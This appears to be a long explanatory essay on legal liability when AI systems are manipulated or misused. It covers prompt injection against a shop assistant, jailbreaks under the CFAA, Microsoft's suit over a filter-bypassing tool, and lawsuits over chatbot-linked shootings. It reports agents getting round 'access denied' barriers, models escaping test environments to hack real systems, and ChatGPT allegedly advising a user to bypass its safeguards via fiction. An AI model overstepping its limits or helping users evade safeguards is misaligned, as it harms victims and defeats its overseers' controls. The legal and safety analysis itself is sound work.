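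Such limits work only if they have no gaps. OpenAI tested how its models respond to barriers, such as an "access denied" message, in simulated office work. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The stakes were mostly low and OpenAI had switched off other controls, but a deployer who blocks one path to a file and leaves another open should expect an agent to find the open one. The software that enforces a limit can also have flaws. CyberScoop reports that in the summer of 2026 models from several leading companies escaped their internal testing environments and in some cases hacked real systems.

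Permission limits also guard against only the harms the deployer thought of. The divided assistant cannot leak a card number, but it could still give a customer dangerous advice about a product.

### Asking a person first

The deployer can require a person's approval before the agent takes actions that are useful but too risky to automate, such as making payments, sending messages or deleting files.

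OpenAI gives its agents written instructions that list when they must stop and ask the user. It tested their effect on models in realistic workplace software with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The written instructions cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, while its rate of data leaks stayed about the same, at 4.3% without the written instructions and 4.5% with them. OpenAI made these tests deliberately difficult, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. The rates also count accidents and manipulation together.

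A model that is told to ask the customer before paying may fail to do so. Approval is a much stronger safeguard when separate software holds the payment until the customer presses a button. That software should also display the recipient and the amount itself, because a manipulated assistant could describe a theft as a delivery fee. People who see dozens of approval requests a day tend to stop reading them, so a deployer does better to ask rarely, and only about actions that matter.

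The user has fewer options. She can decline to connect her email or bank account, give an agent a payment card with a low limit, or run a coding agent on a computer that holds nothing valuable. These precautions work for the same reason the shop's do, but she loses some of the convenience she wanted from the agent. They would not have helped the shop's customer much. The customer asked a question on a website that did not disclose that the assistant could both read strangers' text and access her payment details.

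### What records can prove

If the defences fail, the shop's logs are the best evidence of what happened. They should include the exact review, whether the assistant read it before or after the customer's question, and the address the data was sent to. Recording the model version, the system prompt and the permissions in force would also help, since any of these may change before a trial.

A log showing that the leak followed the review does not quite prove that the review caused it. An expert could test this by rerunning the assistant many times with the review and many times without it. If the leak appeared often with the review and never without it, the cause would fairly clearly be the review rather than an unrelated malfunction. The test requires the same version of the model, and if the model is closed, only the developer could still have it.

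Logs are weaker evidence of who was responsible, since someone else may have stolen and used the named customer's key. A company that expects to be sued also has a reason to delete or alter its logs. Logs are easier to trust when an outside party holds copies or when digital fingerprints reveal later changes.

Anthropic almost always deletes retained traffic after 30 days, which protects customers' privacy but may be before a victim learns that AI was involved. American courts expect a company to preserve relevant records once it anticipates a lawsuit, but by then it may have already deleted them in the normal course of business.

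Provenance marks can show part of the history of images, video and text that circulate publicly. One kind is a signed label attached to a file, stating which program made it and sometimes how people edited it later. The signature makes tampering detectable, but a screenshot does not include the label. Another kind is a watermark, a faint pattern in the content itself. It survives some copying, but heavy editing weakens it, as does rewriting in the case of text.

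A valid mark is good evidence that a particular company's system produced a fake image. It does not normally identify the person who asked for the image or show whether they had to defeat a safeguard to get it. To find this out, the victim also needs the developer's account records. A missing mark proves very little, because someone may have removed it or used an open-weight model that never added one.

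## Is the person who manipulates the system liable?

Someone who uses an AI system to defraud, threaten or hack people commits the same wrong as someone who does it with any other tool. The outsider in the shop example committed theft and fraud when he used stolen payment details to take $100,000, and the customer can sue him for the money however he obtained the details. Police approach real cases in much the same way. In 2026 they charged a Sydney man over an alleged breach of court data. Information Age's *Sydney man allegedly used ChatGPT in court data breach* (2026) reports that police say the chatbot helped write code and provided "coaching", but the alleged breach would be just as illegal without that help.

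### Intent, and acting through a machine

Most crimes require a guilty state of mind as well as a harmful act. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* explains that American criminal statutes usually require the defendant to have acted knowingly. He must have known the facts that made his conduct criminal, but he need not have known it was illegal. Deliberately avoiding the facts can count as knowing them.

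A planted instruction is often good evidence of intent, since nobody has an innocent reason to hide a request for customers' card numbers in a product review. Intent is harder to prove when the system does something its manipulator did not want. Suppose a prankster hides a line in a review telling AI assistants to answer in rhyme, and this somehow leads the shop's assistant to cancel forty orders. He meant to manipulate the assistant but not to destroy anything, so he would not have committed a crime that requires intent to cause damage. A negligence claim by the shop would probably fail too, because its loss is purely financial.

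An outsider who manipulates a shop's AI assistant into sending him data may argue that the assistant sent it, not he. Criminal law dealt with this kind of excuse long before computers. If a man hands a nurse a poisoned syringe, tells her it is medicine, and the patient she injects dies, he is guilty of murder and the unknowing nurse is not. Federal law treats anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" as if he had done it himself, provided the act would then be a federal crime. Courts developed this rule for human intermediaries and may not need it for an AI system, because they can treat the system as the outsider's tool.

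People who sell jailbreaks, or software for running them, are less directly involved in the crime. To convict them of helping, prosecutors have to show that they wanted the crime to succeed, not just that they knew some customers were criminals. Just Security compares two prosecutions. FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after official warnings, but it gave them the same service as everyone else, and the Justice Department dropped the case four days into the trial. Staff at Backpage, a classified ads site, edited prostitution ads and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderators. Two of its officers pleaded guilty, and prosecutors won convictions against three more. Someone who sells a tool built to defeat safeguards, with instructions, looks much more like Backpage than FedEx.

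### Is a jailbreak hacking?

The harder question is whether getting past a safeguard is unlawful in itself. The answer matters when a user extracts instructions for a bomb and does nothing with them, or when a company wants to stop a manipulator before anyone gets hurt.

The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking. Among other things, it forbids obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". The first phrase covers someone with no right to use the computer. The second covers someone who is allowed to use it but obtains or alters information in it that he is not entitled to obtain or alter.

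The Supreme Court read the second phrase narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a police database for a licence plate in return for money, although his department allowed such searches only for police work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his access, because he was entitled to obtain that information, whatever his reason. It described access as a gate that is either up or down, so a person exceeds their access only by entering a part of the computer that is closed to them. The Court did not decide whether a contract or written policy can close the gate, or only a technical barrier.

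This makes jailbreaks awkward to prosecute, because the user has permission to talk to the chatbot and his bad purpose is irrelevant. *Hacking Generative AI* (Kilovaty, 2025), an article in the Loyola of Los Angeles Law Review, argues that the safeguard is itself a gate. It calls the attack "prompt injection", but its examples are mostly jailbreaks.

An earlier summary, *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (Kilovaty, 2024), sets out the argument for criminal liability. The developer has used code to block certain content, so a user who gets round the code reaches something the developer did not authorise. That content is information obtained from a computer, even if the model composes it on the spot. The user also acts intentionally, and the prompt is sometimes proof of this. In one experiment, a model refused to draft a post encouraging drunk driving until researchers added a string of letters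 and symbols that nobody would type by accident. Kilovaty compares this kind of manipulation to SQL injection, which courts and scholars already regard as illegal.

One objection is that many safeguards are poor gates. Kilovaty describes the restrictions as "hard-coded", but a model trained to refuse a request only tends to do so, and it may answer a slightly reworded version an hour later. Orin Kerr, a leading scholar of computer crime, would apply the CFAA only to someone who gets past a "real barrier" and not a "speed bump", and Kilovaty admits that this distinction is hard to apply to generative AI. If every refusal counted as a gate, a novelist who rewords a question about poisons until the chatbot answers might be committing a federal crime. A separate filter that blocks requests is a more plausible gate.

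The comparison with SQL injection also has a weakness, because SQL injection typically retrieves existing records that the site keeps from visitors, whereas a jailbroken model usually writes something new. The CFAA's definition of exceeding access refers to information "in the computer", and it is at least doubtful that this covers an answer the model has not yet written. Kilovaty thinks it makes little difference whether the information was stored or generated. But under the rule of lenity, courts resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

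The penalties also fit badly. Obtaining information worth more than $5,000 can make the offence a felony, whether or not the information is dangerous. Obtaining a customer list could therefore carry a heavier penalty than obtaining working malware. Kilovaty would reserve prosecution for the most harmful cases and suggests that courts may need a new approach based on the user's intent and the nature of the content. That seems more like an argument for a new statute than an interpretation of the current one.

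### A user, an outsider and a thief

The argument is weakest against someone who only types into a public chatbot, and stronger if that person extracts something the company has stored and kept secret, such as its system prompt. OpenEvidence, which runs a medical chatbot, sued its rival Pathway Medical in February 2025, alleging that Pathway had used stolen credentials and dozens of prompt injections to extract such information. According to JD Supra's summary of Pathway's motion to dismiss, Pathway argued that OpenEvidence had not alleged access to any nonpublic information, and that questioning a system through its public interface is lawful reverse engineering.

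No judge decided the point in that case. OpenEvidence dropped the suit in October 2025 after Doximity, another company it was suing, bought Pathway, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). OpenEvidence then settled a similar suit against Veracity Health. Doximity was still fighting OpenEvidence's suit against it that November.

A user who jailbreaks a chatbot has probably broken its terms of use, whether or not he has committed a crime. Microsoft's customer agreement, for example, forbids customers to "work around any technical limitations". The provider can close his account or sue him for its own losses, and the breach may help it defend against a victim's claim. But the victim is not a party to that contract and normally cannot sue for its breach.

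An outsider who plants text in an email or a review has not agreed to any terms. In *Ignore Prior Instructions*, Khanna, a Cornell undergraduate, points out that the outsider never bypasses an access barrier either. He writes where he is allowed to write, and an AI agent authorized to read the text carries out the instructions in it. Khanna concludes that a gap in the CFAA leaves the attack uncovered.

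The gap may be smaller than that. In 1991 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a student whose worm spread across the early internet partly through a flaw in a mail program. Anyone could send mail to those computers, but Morris had not used the program for anything like its intended function, and the court treated that as unauthorised access. A prosecutor could make the same argument about an email written to make an AI assistant hand over files.

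A recent ruling could help either side. Perplexity, an AI company, offers an agent that shops on Amazon for its users, and Amazon sued under the CFAA and a similar California law. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted an order blocking the agent. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes the court's finding that "the user who ‘accessed’ Amazon's computers" was the customer, not Perplexity. The court called the agent "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and it relied partly on the rule of lenity because Amazon's theory might have made ordinary users criminals.

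If access belongs to whoever directs the tool, the outsider accessed the shop's payment records without permission when the assistant obeyed him. His lawyer would answer that the access was the customer's because she started the assistant. The judges did not have to consider a tool that follows a stranger's orders. McCarthy (2026) stresses in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that they limited the decision to the facts before them and left tort claims open.

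Another part of the CFAA covers anyone who knowingly transmits a "program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a computer without authorisation, even if they never access anything. Khanna doubts that ordinary language counts, although a planted sentence is surely "information". The bigger obstacle to liability is that damage means impairing data or a system. An instruction to delete the shop's files would count as damage, but one to copy card numbers might not.

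The easy case is a thief who uses a stolen key to access a computer. He does so without authorisation on any reading of *Van Buren*, because the computer is closed to anyone without a key and he has no right to use the one he holds.

### Microsoft's lawsuit

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes a business built on API keys stolen from Microsoft's customers. The group allegedly wrote a program called de3u, which let people with little technical skill request images from OpenAI's DALL-E model, and ran a relay server that sent the requests to Microsoft under the stolen keys. De3u was designed to stop Microsoft's system from rewriting prompts, and it reported when a filter rejected one, which helped the group learn how to get past the filters. Microsoft says the defendants made thousands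 of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

Microsoft brought seven claims. One was under the CFAA, and two were under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works and supplying tools for doing so. Microsoft also alleged racketeering, misuse of its trademark (which its system embeds in the images), interference with its computers and interference with its customer contracts. It asked for an injunction, damages and the defendants' profits. On each copyright claim, it seeks $200 to $2,500 per violation for at least 2,500 violations, a total of $500,000 to $6.25 million.

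Microsoft's claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) rests on the stolen keys. Microsoft emphasises that its computers are not open to the public and that customers must identify themselves to gain access. The bypassed filters matter more to the copyright claims, in which Microsoft treats its filtering software as a protected work. Even if Microsoft won on every claim, the ruling would therefore do little to settle whether a paying customer who jailbreaks a model violates the CFAA.

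The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) recounts that members of the group then began blaming one another, some in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. In February 2025 the company named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It withheld the names of two people it had identified in the United States to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations, and said it was preparing referrals to the police. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, which covers the company's operations up to June 2026, reports the seizure of the group's domains but mentions no judgment, damages or arrests.

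### Researchers who break safeguards on purpose

Security researchers use the same jailbreaks as attackers. A good purpose is not clearly a defence under the CFAA, since *Van Buren* makes purpose largely irrelevant. If courts accepted Kilovaty's theory, researchers would be easy to sue because they publish their methods under their own names.

In *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar describe a March 2024 appeal in which 23 AI experts called for legal and technical protection for people who test AI systems in good faith. The experts wanted developers to promise not to sue these researchers or suspend their accounts. In 2022 the Justice Department had already told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research, but that policy does not stop a company from suing. It also concerns security flaws, so someone who tests whether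 a chatbot gives racist answers may not qualify.

In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting AI researchers from the ban on breaking digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' main obstacle was AI companies' control over accounts and terms of use, which an exemption would not change.

Permission is a researcher's safest protection against liability. A developer that pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, as Anthropic does, authorises the tests in advance, but it decides which flaws they may look for. A researcher who wants to plant instructions where a shop's live assistant will read them needs the shop's permission too, and should keep real customers' data out of the test.

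### Why the victim often gets nothing

The CFAA lets victims sue, but mainly for the cost of investigating and repairing computers or for losses from interrupted service. Microsoft's losses fit this description, since its staff and lawyers spent months on its case. The shop's customer lost money from her account, so she would have to rely on ordinary claims for fraud and theft.

The customer would first need the outsider's name. A court can order the website that published the review to hand over his email address and connection records, but these may lead only to a stolen account or a rented server. Even with its own cybercrime unit and a court order, Microsoft took more than two months to name four people, all of them abroad. To collect an American judgment from a foreign defendant, the customer would have to ask a court in his country to enforce it, which is expensive in Britain and has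 almost no chance of success in Iran.

Even a thief whom the courts can reach may have no money. In February 2026 an Egyptian court sentenced members of another group that Microsoft had pursued, which sold kits for stealing passwords, to two to three years in prison and fines of about $30,000, but fines normally go to the state rather than the victim. Liability insurance usually excludes deliberate wrongdoing, so an insurer is unlikely to pay for the thief. If he has already spent the $100,000, the customer can win her case and still recover nothing. The shop and the developer are easy to find and probably insured.

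## Does a user's crime free the developer from responsibility?

When the manipulator has vanished or has no money, victims turn to the developer, which usually answers that someone else committed the crime. Under American law, a user's crime can end the developer's responsibility, but not if it is what the developer should have guarded against. Courts decide this by examining duty, breach and cause. The cases now testing this for AI concern shootings, a killing and stalking. Their victims start from a better position than the shop's customer did, because negligence law protects people against physical injury even if they had no contract.

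### Did the developer owe the victim any care?

American judges often consult the Restatements, summaries of judge-made law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers. A Restatement does not bind a court unless the court adopts it. Section 19 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, in the volume on physical harm, provides that conduct can be careless because it "foreseeably combines with or permits" someone else's misconduct. For example, a hotel that gives a room key to anyone who asks is careless because a thief might ask for one.

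Read literally, section 19 would cover nearly every car dealer and gun shop, since both know that some of their customers will hurt people. A comment on the section addresses these ordinary sales, and judges limit the seller's duty in such cases. A dealer can predict that a few buyers in every thousand will drive drunk but cannot tell which ones, so the only fully effective precaution would be to stop selling cars. Judges would rather leave that choice to legislatures than to juries in individual cases.

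The limit does not apply when the seller can see that a particular buyer is dangerous. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), a man who had been drinking heavily bought a rifle and shot his former girlfriend, leaving her paralysed. Florida's Supreme Court held that a shop can be liable for selling a gun to a buyer it knows is drunk.

The developer of a closed model resembles the car dealer when a customer signs up, but a month later it may resemble K-Mart. It knows almost nothing about the millions of people it admits, but it then receives every word they type and can refuse a request or close the account. The developer of an open-weight model stays in the dealer's position because it sees nothing after the download. The argument for a duty towards a particular user's victims is therefore stronger against the company that kept more control. This is awkward, because control also makes misuse easier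 to stop.

Two California decisions illustrate the difference between encouraging a danger and failing to prevent one. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered prizes to listeners who could find a disc jockey driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers raced each other to reach him and forced another driver off the road, killing him. The state's Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the station because its contest had encouraged the reckless driving. In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a driver using FaceTime, Apple's video-calling app, hit a family's car and killed a five-year-old girl. Apple had patented a way to lock out drivers but had not built it into the phone. A state appeals court nonetheless found that Apple had no duty of care to the family. It considered the link between the phone's design and the crash too remote, and the burden of imposing a duty too heavy.

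A chatbot looks more like the radio station if it encourages a violent user, and more like the phone if it only fails to stop him. That is why plaintiffs' lawyers emphasise what ChatGPT wrote, while OpenAI's lawyers emphasise their argument that the company had no duty to warn.

### The duty to warn

Someone who merely knows of a danger, such as a train passenger who overhears a murder plot, generally has no legal duty to act. The law makes exceptions for certain relationships, and the best known comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at a university clinic that he intended to kill a young woman, who was readily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police briefly detained him and let him go. Nobody warned her, and about two months later he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes,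 or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

Four years later, in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court declined to extend the duty to a threat against nobody in particular. A county had released a juvenile offender who had said he would kill a young child in his neighbourhood, and he did so within a day. The court held that the county had no duty to warn the neighbourhood, because he had not named or indicated a particular child. California's legislature has since limited therapists' liability for failing to protect others to cases where the patient communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

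OpenAI relies on this line of cases in the litigation over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, says the company denies having a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn". The comparison favours OpenAI in some ways. A therapist is professionally trained to judge danger, sees perhaps a few dozen people a week, and has met the patient, whereas a chatbot company has not met its users. But the company has complete transcripts, which few therapists have, and OpenAI employs investigators to read the worrying ones.

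Even if *Tarasoff* applies, a user who describes shooting people at a school may not have identified a specific victim. A court could treat the pupils of one small school as an identifiable group, but it would need evidence that the user had indicated which school.

Plaintiffs can also argue that the developer voluntarily took on the protection of others. Anyone who does so must use reasonable care, at least if carelessness increases the danger or others rely on the protection. In a blog post after the first Tumbler Ridge suits, OpenAI wrote that when conversations show "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, we notify law enforcement" (quoted in Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). That statement came too late for anyone in Tumbler Ridge to have relied on it, but it may be more useful to later victims.

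### How much care is reasonable?

If the developer owed a duty, the next step is to ask whether it took reasonable care. The standard way of putting this comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which an unattended barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

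B < P × L

If a safeguard reduces a risk without removing it, P should be the reduction in probability. Suppose a developer could hire a team to review accounts that its filters flag for planned violence. The team would cost $5 million a year and cut the yearly chance of an attack planned with the chatbot's help from 10% to 4%. If such an attack causes $100 million of harm, the team prevents an expected loss of 0.06 × $100 million, or $6 million a year. That is more than the team costs, so going without it would be careless.

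The answer changes if the team makes mistakes. If it wrongly reports one in every 100,000 of the company's 500 million users to the police each year, it reports 5,000 innocent people. If each report costs the person concerned $400 in distress, lost time and legal advice, the burden rises from $5 million to $7 million, and the precaution no longer passes the test. All of these numbers are invented, and a lawyer for either side could argue for very different ones. Few juries do this calculation. The formula is still useful because it makes each side say which number it disputes, and because it includes the costs to people who are not in court.

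Ramakrishnan defends negligence partly by arguing that it accounts for "externalized benefits", the good a model does for people who never pay its developer, better than rival liability rules do. A strictly liable company would have to pay for crimes committed with its model but could not charge for all the good the model does, so it might withhold a model that is worthwhile overall.

In practice, claimants often prove carelessness by comparing the defendant with its competitors. They would want evidence like FAR.AI's test of four leading models. A developer that left open a well-known jailbreak its competitors had closed would struggle to argue that closing it was too expensive. But if a skilled attacker spent seven hours inventing a new technique, the developer might have taken reasonable care even though the attack succeeded.

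Ramakrishnan would also let a case reach a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong if the model acted in a way closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, or plainly fell short of the safety people may legitimately expect. Product liability already has a similar rule for malfunctions. It is less clear how his proposal would work when a user deliberately provoked the behaviour, since the developer would argue that the model malfunctioned only because of what the user did.

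### When a crime breaks the chain

Causation involves two questions. The factual one is whether the harm would have happened anyway. If a chatbot gave a gunman information he could have found on the first page of any search engine's results, the developer can argue that the chatbot's answer made no difference. That argument is weaker if the chatbot encouraged him, for example by replying that his plan made sense, because search results would not have included that reply. But it is hard to prove that encouragement contributed to the harm, particularly when the person who received it is dead.

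The other question is whether the crime is a superseding cause, a later event that ends the earlier actor's responsibility. Older decisions tended to treat a deliberate crime as superseding almost by definition. The modern rule makes a broad exception, under which a crime is not superseding if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless.

In *Hines v. Garrett*, a Virginia case from 1921, a train carried an eighteen-year-old woman past her station, and the conductor had her walk back along a route known to be dangerous. Two men raped her on the way. The railway could not escape liability by blaming them, because the risk of such an attack was what made it careless to have her walk. Section 34 of the *Restatement (Third)* generalises the point by limiting liability to harms that result from "the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious".

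The same reasoning applies to a developer that neglects its safeguards against planning violence. Those safeguards exist because some users will be violent, so the developer can't claim that a violent user was a surprise. The rule also limits a developer's liability. Suppose a developer's only failing was to let children use a chatbot without an age check, and a forty-year-old then used it to plan a robbery. Omitting the age check was careless because children might be harmed, and a robbery planned by an adult is a different kind of harm.

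A jailbreak therefore seems to matter more to whether the developer breached its duty of care than to causation. If an ingenious user defeated reasonable safeguards, the developer was not careless and the question of superseding cause never arises. If the safeguards were poor and the user bypassed them with a familiar trick, that trick was one of the risks the developer should have guarded against. The developer could still argue that a particular user's conduct was too extraordinary to foresee.

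### Foreseeable misuse and the unforeseeable user

Developers publish tests of jailbreaks, so it is hard for them to argue that misuse is unforeseeable. But they could not predict from those tests that a particular person would attack a particular school in February. Each side can therefore win the argument about foreseeability by choosing how specific the question should be.

In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), a man was injured when his trenching machine hit an underground cable. Florida's Supreme Court distinguished the foreseeability required for duty from that required for causation. A defendant owes a duty if its conduct foreseeably created a general "zone of risk" for other people. Causation requires that the specific injury was a foreseeable result of that conduct, though the defendant need not have foreseen the exact sequence of events. In Florida, general evidence of misuse can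 therefore establish a duty without proving causation.

In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane argues that the companies that create AI systems should bear most of the responsibility for foreseeing harmful behaviour. She argues that ordinary people cannot predict this behaviour because they instinctively expect a system that talks like a person to behave like one. The companies could predict much more of it by testing their systems, but currently have little incentive to do so. Rane proposes that courts should presume AI behaviour to be less predictable than human behaviour. A company could rebut this presumption by publishing a full analysis of how its model behaves, having independent parties test it on a representative range of real uses, and releasing data and code that others can verify. She also points to recent litigation over Tesla's Autopilot, in which the company blamed a driver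 for failing to prevent a fatal crash but did not persuade the jury.

Rane is writing about systems that go wrong by themselves, so her argument needs some adjustment for a user's crime. People are more familiar with murder than with neural networks. But her argument still applies well to how the model will respond to a would-be murderer, because only the developer can find out, for example, whether it will keep refusing after the fortieth attempt or start to agree with him.

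The opposing view is that such tests show little more than that misuse is possible. An expert who breaks a safeguard in ten minutes has not shown how many users will try, how many of those are dangerous, or whether the answers would help them. The P in Hand's formula is the probability of harm, and a jailbreak's success rate is only one factor in it. If general awareness of misuse were enough for liability, every maker of a versatile tool would have to pay for the harm caused by its customers' crimes. *Modisette* supports this objection, because Apple's patent showed that it had considered drivers using its phones, yet the court held that it owed no duty.

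Another practical worry about using published tests as evidence is that liability may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. Ramakrishnan expects this effect and finds it especially disturbing because society depends on those same companies to discover the risks. He concludes that liability alone is "in certain respects perverse" and that government bodies or neutral experts need powers to check the work in advance. Courts can reduce this problem by asking what a careful developer would have found, so that ignorance is no defence. American evidence law already addresses a similar problem with repairs by generally barring claimants from using a company's later fix to prove that it was careless before, but that protection does not normally cover a damaging test report written before the accident.

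How much a developer must know about a user depends largely on the precaution in question. General knowledge that people misuse models is enough to make it reasonable to train a model to refuse, close known jailbreaks and run a filter, even if the developer doesn't know who will misuse it. Calling the police about someone makes sense only if the developer has reason to think that this person is dangerous. Claimants can therefore rely on red-team reports to argue that the safeguards were too weak, but they need evidence about the user to argue that the developer should have warned somebody.

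### The Florida State University suits

According to Bond's review of court filings, claimants had brought more than 30 suits against AI companies by September 2026 over suicides, shootings and other harm involving chatbot users. Claimants filed another 30 that month. Most of the suits concern ChatGPT.

Several lawsuits arise from the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. One survivor has sued OpenAI and more than a dozen of its affiliates (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

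OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a woman's suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plan and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A widow's filing disputes a separate defence based on the First Amendment (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

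The court has not yet accepted either side's arguments. *McCain* should make duty the easier element for the plaintiffs to prove, because a company that offers a chatbot to the public arguably creates a zone of risk. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which concerned a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida let negligence claims against another chatbot company go ahead. Causation is likely to be harder to prove. Unless the plaintiffs can show that somebody at OpenAI had reviewed the gunman's conversations, they will have to prove that the conversations themselves revealed his intentions, and that better safeguards would have detected this and changed the outcome.

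### Tumbler Ridge

The Tumbler Ridge suits involve a user whom OpenAI had already singled out, which the Florida suits may not. On February 10, 2026, eighteen-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a staff member at the local secondary school, and finally herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

Some of the history is undisputed. In June 2025, eight months before the shooting, OpenAI's systems flagged Van Rootselaar's account and the company banned it. Staff debated whether to tell the police, and OpenAI decided not to. She then opened a second account, which the company says it did not discover until after the shooting. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

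The remaining claims are allegations. Families of seven victims sued in April, and thirty people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on September 2. According to Bond, they allege that OpenAI's investigators found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that the public relations team overruled them. British Columbia's government sued in October. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports that the province's complaint also alleges that company leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, says it is "absolutely false" that the head of global affairs was involved in the original decision, and denies that public relations played any part.

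If the allegation about the investigators is true, this case is about as close to *K-Mart* as a chatbot case is likely to get. OpenAI would have known that a specific user was dangerous, from people whose job was to recognise dangerous users. But it closed the account, which is the equivalent of refusing the sale. The plaintiffs therefore have to argue either that closing an account is not enough when the user can open another within minutes, or that OpenAI should also have warned the police.

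OpenAI's first defence is that the lawsuits belong in Canada. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) quotes its argument that the suits will overlap with Canada's examination of "its own institutions and policy choices". The police officers, mental-health providers and school officials who might explain what went wrong are in British Columbia, where a California court cannot compel them to testify. This argument is partly about convenience, but it also hints at OpenAI's defence on causation, which is that other people knew things about Van Rootselaar and had more power to intervene than OpenAI did.

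OpenAI then filed dozens of motions to dismiss, Weichel (2026) reported in September in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. A less redacted version of its argument became public on December 7, according to *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), by the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. By the company's count, ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar over 1,800 times and suggested more than 500 times that she seek professional help. OpenAI also disputes the claim that updates in the autumn of 2025 made violent material easier for her to get. It says that after a series of cautious replies, she complained about the new versions and said she would use another company's model, and that her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90%.

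The 1,800 refusals are good evidence that the safeguards often worked. They don't show how many dangerous requests ChatGPT answered, and one bad answer could matter more than all of the refusals. The number may also help the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI knew something about the risk this user posed, because its system had refused him so many times. OpenAI can reply that no employee decides on an automated refusal, and that the model may have refused many of the prompts for reasons unrelated to violence against real people. The full logs should show which reading is right.

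If Van Rootselaar had largely stopped using ChatGPT months before the attack, OpenAI can argue that the chatbot's later answers did little to cause it. That argument would not address the claim that the company should have called the police in June. For that claim, the plaintiffs have to prove what the police would have done with the information, and that it would have prevented a shooting eight months later.

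It is also disputed whether Van Rootselaar evaded the safeguards or they simply failed, and the published accounts suggest some of both. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes two Mother Jones articles that relied partly on unnamed sources. According to these articles, ChatGPT told her that she could get round its safeguards by presenting mass-shooting scenarios as fictional. It also called an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer "super cute" and later suggested improvements. If the first account is accurate, OpenAI will have trouble arguing that she manipulated ChatGPT, because ChatGPT supplied the method. The praise would be an ordinary failure of the safeguards, since it required no trick.

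In the only significant ruling so far, on December 3, the federal judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, refused to seal the chat excerpts in the court papers in full and allowed only narrow redactions, mainly of operational guidance on making weapons. She found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, applies to ChatGPT. She also said a central issue is how the chatbot responded to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". The ruling does not decide whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty. If the case stays in California, the court may also have to decide whether British Columbia's law governs parts of it.

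### A stalker and a killing at home

*Doe v. OpenAI*, brought by a stalking victim, avoids one difficulty in the shooting cases, where the developer has to find one dangerous person among hundreds of millions of users. A stalker has a particular target, who is often alive and able to complain. If she tells the developer who is using its chatbot against her, the developer has a name, an account to examine and an identifiable person at risk, which brings the facts much nearer to *Tarasoff*. It would still have to check her story, since a stalker could use the same complaint procedure to cut off his victim's account.

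Unlike an award of damages, a restraining order like the one disputed in *Doe* can require a company to take a specific step, such as suspending an account, while the danger continues. To get a temporary order, a claimant generally has to show that she is likely to suffer serious harm without it and has a reasonable prospect of winning. The judge's decision to grant or refuse the order does not settle whether the company is liable.

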